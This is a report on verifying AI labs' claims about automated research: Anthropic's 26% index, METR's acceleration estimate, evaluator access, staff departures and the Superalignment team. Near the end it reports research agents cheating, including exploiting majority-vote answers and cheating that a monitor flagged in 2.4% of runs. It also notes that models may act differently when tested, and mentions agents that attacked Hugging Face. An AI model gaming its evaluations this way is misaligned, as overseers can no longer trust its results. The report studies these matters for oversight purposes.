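Eleven days later, Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", according to which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

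More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That includes the 26% at AL4, so about 64% or slightly more was at AL3. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* instead puts the share done in collaboration at about 90%, and a reader who added the 26% at AL4 would get 116%.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, sets out the method:

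1. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including messages on Slack, the company's chat program.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The rater is the main weakness. Two Claude models may share the same blind spots, so the second is a poor check on the first. If an engineer writes on Slack that "Claude did the whole thing", both might rate the work as entirely Claude's, even if the engineer spent a day explaining the task. The evidence is also likely to omit work that leaves no written trace, such as an argument over lunch about which idea to drop, and people probably do nearly all of that work.

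The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters just as much. If a stricter rater thought that ten of the 26 percentage points involved close direction rather than supervision, the headline figure would fall to 16%. How tasks are weighted could have a larger effect. If Claude led 26 of a hypothetical lab's 100 tasks, and those took one hour each while the other 74 took ten hours each, it would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours (26 ÷ 766).

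The rise in the share is more informative than its level. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. A rater that was equally generous at both dates would be unlikely to produce this increase if the true share had stayed flat. But a small improvement could produce a large increase if many tasks were already just below the AL4 threshold.

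Anthropic could make the figure much more credible by letting outsiders grade a random sample of tasks by hand. A sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 16%.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, similarly argues that if writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project can't finish more than twice as fast, however much code the agents produce. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the result does depend on how far researchers can replace slow steps with extra coding.

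### The perplexity of base models

OpenAI has also published a measure of its base models' perplexity. A base model is a language model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, taking the *N*-th root, and dividing 1 by the result.

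For example, suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The geometric mean of these is ¼, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is less open to dispute than the intern's success rate or Anthropic's index because no person or AI system has to rate anything. But it depends on the text, since a model will do well on a document that was in its training data, and better on routine computer code than on poetry. It also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Two models that each give a passage a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ predict it equally well, but if one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 2⁶ = 64 and 2⁴ = 16. A fair comparison therefore requires the same text,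 unseen by both models, and a unit that is the same for both, such as characters.

Falling perplexity would be good evidence that base models are improving. It wouldn't show whether better ideas, more computing power or AI agents were responsible, and it doesn't measure the skills models gain in later training. Nobody knows how much research ability a given perplexity implies, so it can't confirm a claim of AGI.

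### What the agents did in an outside study

Researchers outside the labs have tested the same kind of ability on models they could use. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which they give an agent the central question of a good unpublished research paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

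The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One covered the personas of language models and how far people can control them, and the other covered detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and web access for each paper.

The authors rejected both results, giving the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

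The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Eleven collaborators who study AI agents for a living had predicted how this part would go, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Their research judgement was much worse. The agent on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model usage. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying another approach.

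The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work they were grading. Each grader had also answered the question in their own way, and some of them co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues reduced one other worry by repeating the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Ordinary peer review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

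The study fits OpenAI's claim well. Its agents could handle the engineering but couldn't tell a dead end from a promising idea, which is roughly what one would expect of an intern. The results count against the stronger claim that these models could replace the researchers who supervise them, but they can't refute that claim about newer, unreleased models. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at a frontier lab is open-ended research and how much is improving a score that a computer can check, which suits agents better.

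### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a more cautious finding than its 26% figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. This finding was reassuring at the time because a lab preparing to sell shares might be expected to boast about its speed.

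METR reached a higher estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. thezvi quotes its report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

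The two findings measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the present pace with the past. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic would then be working about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than twice as fast. The dates also differ, and METR's estimate includes models that finished training after August.

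Some doubt about the August report remains. METR saw a private version as well as the public one, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR describes weaknesses in its own estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve fastest on such tasks. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of later growth to growth in that period. For example, if models normally gain 10 points a year but gained only 8 a year in the comparison period, a later gain of 16 in one year looks like a doubling but is 1.6 times the normal pace.

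Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, finding that the automated-research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the survey had a small sample, poor framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable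 models, but the November findings seem to support the last objection.

The largest obstacle for a reader is that Anthropic could redact the November report, which was about 100 pages long in METR's full version, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but a lab could give the same ones for hiding evidence that embarrassed it.

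### Four levels of outside access

What an outsider can verify depends on what the lab lets them see.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Claims it can test | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | The released model with its safeguards | What that model can do | Anything about unreleased models or work inside the lab |
| Early access | A model before release, sometimes without safety filters | What the new model can do, and whether the lab's scores are repeatable | How much AI helped to build it |
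| Internals and training records | Training data, logs, internal scores or the model's inner workings | Whether the model saw the test questions, how often people stepped in, whether progress sped up | What is missing from the records |
| Embedded evaluator | A place in the company, with continuing access to staff and systems | Whether the records are complete, and whether a claim stays true | Anything the lab keeps off limits |

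Kirgis and colleagues worked at the first level, with access to the public model. Anyone with this access can find a failure, which is enough to refute a claim that the model can do everything a researcher can. But testing the public model is a poor way to measure a dangerous ability, because the released version may refuse to use it.

Early access lets outside testers check a lab's claims about its model, provided the lab removes the safety filters. A tester who also gets the model's token probabilities could check a perplexity figure on text of their own choosing. The lab should confirm that the version tested is the one it releases, since a model can change in the last weeks of training. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so test results don't guarantee the same behaviour in ordinary use.

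Confirming the claims about OpenAI's intern or Anthropic's index requires at least the third level. An outsider with the session logs could count interventions and grade the uncertain tasks. With the work records behind the index, they could rate the tasks again and check whether Claude's ratings were too high. METR's November report also belongs at this level. It drew on internal scores, computing use, spending on agents and about 15 interviews, although Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

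Records have gaps, and the lab may choose which records to hand over. An embedded evaluator can notice that a project staff often discuss is missing from the files, and can check three months later whether a speed-up lasted. Former employees can sometimes describe such gaps too, but only for the period before they left.

### The arrangements in force

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, so it couldn't check a claim that a new design, rather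 than help from AI agents, had made a model better.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. In the lowest, they make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The second gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact. METR is in the third, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

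OpenAI's pledge is harder to assess. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Reuters described no arrangement at OpenAI comparable to METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI has given METR access to investigate the behaviour and reasoning of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but that access was for an investigation after an incident, not a permanent place in the company.

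METR's November assessment began before the embedded arrangement, and McCandlish says the two are separate. An embedded evaluator might publish something similar, because Anthropic's speed of progress affects its risks. The evaluator might never assess a claim with no obvious effect on risk, such as "Claude is AGI".

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures. A lab that secured its models properly could therefore pass such an audit and still exaggerate what they can do.

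Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission may do this to check whether a company complies with the law, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. An evaluation could directly test a capability, such as breaking into computer networks, but the Commission has no duty to decide whether a model is AGI. Its powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so it may struggle to get access to a model that a lab uses only internally.

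Illinois will require audits from 2028. Such audits usually compare what a developer does with what the law and its own safety rules require, but they could indirectly expose a false capability claim. For example, if a lab's rules require extra security for models above a certain level of cyber skill, an auditor may have to ask how the lab decided that a model was below that level.

| Arrangement | Position | Capability claims | Safeguards |
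|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR in place since October 2026 | Where they affect risk | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Pledged in September 2026 | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Probably not | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | Where they affect risk or compliance | Yes |
| Illinois audits | From 2028 | Probably only where safety rules depend on them | Yes |

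None of the five would have an outsider rule on a declaration of AGI, which was the intended role of the expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract.

### Who pays the evaluator, and who may publish

A company normally pays its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. METR avoids the most direct form of this conflict of interest because it relies on donations and, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no compensation for its evaluations. But labs give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research, and a lab that disliked a report could make METR's work harder by withdrawing them.

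Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. The labs could favour lenient ones, or ones who study questions on which the labs expect to do well. A public body that assigned evaluators would remove that choice. The EU's power to appoint experts is the closest to such an arrangement.

If an evaluator needs the lab's approval to publish, the absence of a critical report may mean that the evaluator found nothing or that the lab blocked publication. METR has better terms with Anthropic, which can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR is also allowed to challenge a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material. It has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Employees may be franker without a manager present, and a finding published a year late is of little use to someone judging a claim today.

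A lab can also reduce an assessor's access during an assessment. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work. METR was going to check how the company divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Globaia notes that Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions, so Anthropic is the only source for the 6% figure.

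According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the subject, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is evidence against the suspicion that METR, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, was looking for acceleration. An evaluator deserves more trust when it reports something it didn't expect than when it confirms its own forecast, but readers still have to trust METR because most of the best evidence is redacted.

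## What a research programme loses when researchers leave

Unlike a claim about an existing system, a lab's goal or forecast depends on who still works there, because somebody has to do the remaining work. A resignation can end a research programme or barely affect it, depending on which parts of the programme the lab loses when the person leaves.

### What leaves and what stays

Suppose eight people at a lab study why a model's answers change when someone rewords a question. Their leader resigns and joins a rival.

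| Part of the programme | In this example | After the resignation | How the lab can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does rewording change the answer? | The lab and the leader both have it | No need |
| Written methods | Code, data, model weights, notes | Stay with the lab | No need |
| Tacit knowledge | Knowing which odd results deserve a second look | Leaves, except for what colleagues have learned | Slowly, through practice |
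| Team | Eight people who know each other's strengths | Loses its leader, and others may follow | Slowly, by working together |
| Compute and money | Chips and a budget | Stay with the lab | Quickly, if it can pay |
| Authority to continue | Permission to use the chips, assign staff and publish | Stays with the lab's managers | At once, by a decision |

The lab keeps most of these parts but may not use them. If managers move the other seven people to a product team, the programme ends, even though the lab still has the code, the chips and all but one of the staff.

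The question can also change without anyone announcing it. A successor might ask how to make the answers change less when a question is reworded, rather than why they change at all. The two sound similar, but the team could do the first through extra training without ever finding out the cause.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, using definitions from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study the sociology of technology. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it in documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be. The code for training a model is explicit, while an engineer's sense that a training run will recover from a sudden rise in errors is mostly tacit.

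*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial even in a field full of equations. It argues that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the work.

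According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project at first expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

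The designers' recollections are weaker evidence than the history, because experts have a reason to think they are irreplaceable. The argument is also about losing a whole generation, whereas when one person leaves an AI lab, their colleagues keep what they learned from working with them. It therefore helps to know how many people share a skill. A junior engineer who is the only one who can keep a large training run stable may be a bigger loss than a famous scientist with five capable deputies.

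### When a leading scientist dies

The effect of a resignation is hard to measure because people often resign when a programme is already in trouble. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how the work was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 faculty members at US medical schools who had coauthored papers with eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The 112 scientists died between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. The study counted the coauthors' papers, giving more weight to those in journals whose articles get more citations, and compared most of the coauthors with similar coauthors of scientists who hadn't died.

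After a star researcher died, their coauthors' output fell by 8.2%, or by 8.8% without the comparison group. The coauthors' output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%, so the loss was not limited to joint papers. The decline became statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and there was no sign of recovery.

The stars in the study had an average of 47 coauthors each. If those coauthors were all equally productive, the 8.2% fall meant a total loss per star of 47 × 8.2%, or almost four people's output, on top of the star's own.

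The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. The study's estimates imply that output fell by about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% for the rest. (The paper's text gives 12.2% for the first group, which appears to be the extra loss rather than the total.) Coauthors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the star's links to funding panels made no clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues couldn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as favours from journal editors.

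The study is weaker evidence about teams that lose their leader mid-project, because the coauthors had, on average, last published with the star about nine years before the death. Coauthors who had written more papers with the star lost somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died, some suddenly and some after an illness. It compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more.

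Before the death, collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would be about 105, close to the paper's estimate of a 5.2% increase. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream topics and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers, but they mostly didn't build on the star's work. As a result, the star's approach became less prominent even though research on the same question continued. Science as a whole may not have gained much, because the newcomers had moved their effort from other subfields and published no more in total than before.

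Newcomers were most likely to arrive when the star had been especially eminent, which suggests they had been reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. Very few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 sat on the main US funding panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. When a lab loses a dominant researcher, colleagues might likewise try ideas they had kept to themselves.

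### Scientists and buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how German science departments fared after the Nazi government dismissed many scientists and after bombing in the Second World War destroyed buildings and equipment. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. When a department lost 10% of its physical capital, its output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

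A standard deviation measures how much departments differ from one another. If their output follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, while a fall of 0.05 would take it only to the 48th.

This is good evidence that people can be harder to replace than buildings, but the same may not be true of an AI lab. Most research in the 1930s needed far less equipment than training a frontier model does. A theoretical physicist can still work without a building, but someone who trains large models can do very little without chips. The figures also measure the loss to departments, which could be greater than the loss to science because a dismissed scientist who found a post in another country could carry on there.

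### Teams of inventors

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied patent holders, which is closer to the situation at a company. They used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to see what happened to inventors after a co-inventor died early (at 60 or younger, according to the online appendix). A 2015 draft of the paper puts the number of deaths at 4,714. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent count, weighted by citations, was 15% lower.

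Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to "team-specific capital", the value that people build by working together and can't take to a new partner. After ten years together, two engineers may know which of each other's hunches to trust. The effect came from close-knit teams, and the value of a collaboration grew mainly through experience of working together. An equally skilled replacement would therefore not restore the team's output straight away. The study ruled out disruption at the employer as a main cause, but it measured the loss to the co-inventors, not to their companies.

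Teams sometimes stay together after losing their employer. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that US inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after a bankruptcy. But inventors who had worked together were likely to move to the same new company, and those who did became more productive. If the leader in the example above took five of the seven colleagues to the rival, the programme might do better there than at the lab that still owned its code.

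### Why AI labs may be different

An AI team that loses a leading researcher may not lose 8% or 15% of its output. Several differences could make the loss smaller, and others could make it larger.

Unlike a researcher who dies, one who leaves a lab may continue the work at a rival. California, where several of the largest labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Trade secret law still forbids departing researchers to take code or confidential documents, but they keep a general sense of which ideas are promising. A rival may therefore gain what the lab loses, and the field as a whole may lose little. *Pathways to AGI* describes frontier labs as constantly absorbing new talent while losing operational understanding. A lab that loses three experienced people and hires three from its rivals could end up with more tacit knowledge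 than before.

Code and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, stay with the lab, so a model works just as well after its designer leaves. But the weights don't record why the team made its choices or which approaches it tried and dropped. A successor who inherits poor notes might spend months repeating failed experiments.

AI systems also do part of the research now, and an agent's logs can record details that a person might never have written down, such as each setting it tried and the result. This should reduce the loss of engineering knowledge. It may do less to replace research judgement, which is often what makes a senior researcher valuable. Kirgis and colleagues found that judgement was the agents' weak point, though newer models may be better at it.

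The loss could be larger at an AI lab because the company controls the resources that the research needs. More than half of the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* had already led a major government grant of their own, so they could apply for money without asking the star's university. A researcher at an AI lab can't apply elsewhere for time on the company's chips or access to its unreleased model. If the managers stop the programme, the remaining staff have to drop it or leave too.

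Newcomers face the same barrier. In the life sciences, anyone with a laboratory could enter a subfield after a star scientist's death, but outsiders can't join a programme that depends on secret code and an unreleased model. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect insiders to have the advantage in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, but leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. They found effects of a similar size in the subfields that relied most on clinical trials, which also need extensive infrastructure, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The renewal they found in medicine is therefore less likely inside an AI lab, unless the lab hires people with different ideas and lets them use its chips.

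A programme's decline can also cause a resignation. If a lab halves a team's computing power in March and the leader resigns in June, anyone who compares the team's output before and after June will blame the resignation for a loss that began in March. The order of events is better evidence of the cause than the reasons the lab or the leader gives.

### How often do AI researchers move?

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of companies that received the most AI staff took in 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

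The companies at the centre of this network changed fairly often. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of them were still at the centre a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. These are percentages of companies, not of staff who stayed with their employer. The study identified AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, so it includes people at Walmart and General Motors as well as researchers at frontier labs. Its data end in 2022, before most of the competition described in the earlier sections.

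Data on professors have a different gap. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) identified 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors, compared with 208,168 professors who did not move. It doesn't count leaving academia as a move, so a professor who gives up a university post to join an AI company drops out of the data.

Neither study shows how long researchers stay at a particular AI lab. Readers should check who calculated a lab's retention rate, because a recruiter earns money when people move and an investor may own part of the lab. They should also check how it was calculated. If a lab starts the year with 100 researchers, hires 300 more and loses 30 of the original 100, it could report a retention rate of 92.5%, because 370 of the 400 people it employed that year are still there. But only 70% of the people who knew the older work have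 stayed.

Even an accurate retention rate gives every researcher equal weight, so a lab with 1,000 researchers could keep 99% of them and still lose all ten members of one programme.

### Signs that a programme continues

An outsider can look for four signs after a departure:

1. The lab has named a successor. Someone who already worked on the programme is the best choice for continuity, since they will have some of its tacit knowledge. An executive who adds it to five other responsibilities is a weaker sign.
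2. The programme still has compute. Ask for the amount as well as the share. If a lab's total computing power triples while a programme's share falls from 10% to 5%, the programme has 50% more than before, although the lab is giving it a lower priority.
3. The team still produces work on the same question. Papers, code and test results all count, but a new project under the old team's name doesn't.
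4. The lab's commitments are still in force. If it promised to publish a certain test before every release, check whether it did so for the latest release and whether the promise is still on its website.

The second sign is the most informative, because compute costs money and a lab has little reason to give it to a programme it has abandoned. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since labs rarely publish how they divide their chips among programmes. An embedded evaluator could look at the records. Without one, the best public evidence is often an experiment by the team that needed a lot of compute.

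Timing can make the third sign misleading. If a paper takes nine months from the first experiment to publication, everything the team publishes in the nine months after its leader leaves began under that leader. The life scientists' coauthors showed no clear decline for three to four years, partly because it takes time to use up a star's last ideas. AI research moves faster, so a decline might appear sooner, but a burst of papers just after a resignation is still weak evidence that the programme will last.

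A year with few papers isn't strong evidence that the programme has ended, either. If a team averages three papers a year and they appear at random times, it will publish one or none in about 20% of years even when nothing has changed. A lab may also keep results secret because they would be useful to competitors. If the papers stop, the other three signs become more important.

The later work of researchers who left is also worth checking. If they publish on the same question at a new employer, the programme may have moved. The old lab's forecast would then deserve less confidence, even if the goal is no further away.

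## Staff changes at AI labs and what became of the work

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after both of its leaders had left. A competitor then took up the team's plan. When a lab disbands a team, outsiders should therefore check separately whether the team has a successor, whether the work still has compute, whether research on the same question continues and whether the lab's commitments still hold.

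### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

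The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. To train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, they would use other AI systems to help judge the results. They also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose, to check whether their tests could detect the misalignment.

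OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate this. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the first reading would give the team 80 units and the other two would give it 20. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still kept its promise.

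About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of Kahn's sources supported his account. This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, though nobody said how much it got.

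The compute shortage began well before the resignations. Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever never came back to work and no longer directed the team. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after that, while one said they had existed from the start. The sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more compute. The team therefore lost much of its authority about six months before he formally left. Anyone relying on the announcement of his departure would have dated the loss to May 2024.

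Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May, and Leike explained his on 17 May. OpenAI then moved the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25, to other work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

| Sign of continuity | OpenAI after May 2024 | Anthropic |
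|---|---|---|
| Successor | Schulman led alignment but left within three months | Leike leads a team with a similar aim |
| Compute | No team left to receive the 20% | No published figure for Leike's team |
| Work on the same question | Alignment research continues in other teams | Results in April and August 2026 |
| Commitments | The pledge is still on the website | No equivalent pledge |

Another OpenAI safety programme continued after similar losses. The Preparedness team, which assesses models for dangerous abilities, lost two leaders in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a health care project. OpenAI published a new version of the team's framework just as Obsolete reported Candela's move, and in September 2026 it applied the framework's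 thresholds to GPT-6 Astra. Preparedness had a written method and a committee with authority over it, while Superalignment seems to have depended on Sutskever's influence.

### The plan at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner joined later. The two had worked together at OpenAI on a December 2023 paper about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. Because OpenAI had published the paper, any lab could build on its methods.

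The main measure is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained only on the weak model's answers, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike and Kirchner, described how nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to do this. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

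The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to cheat. On a set of math problems, for example, one agent found that the most common answer to each was usually correct, so it could score well without learning anything from the weak model.

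A larger study followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and tried again for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and still worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

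The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed well over half of the gap.

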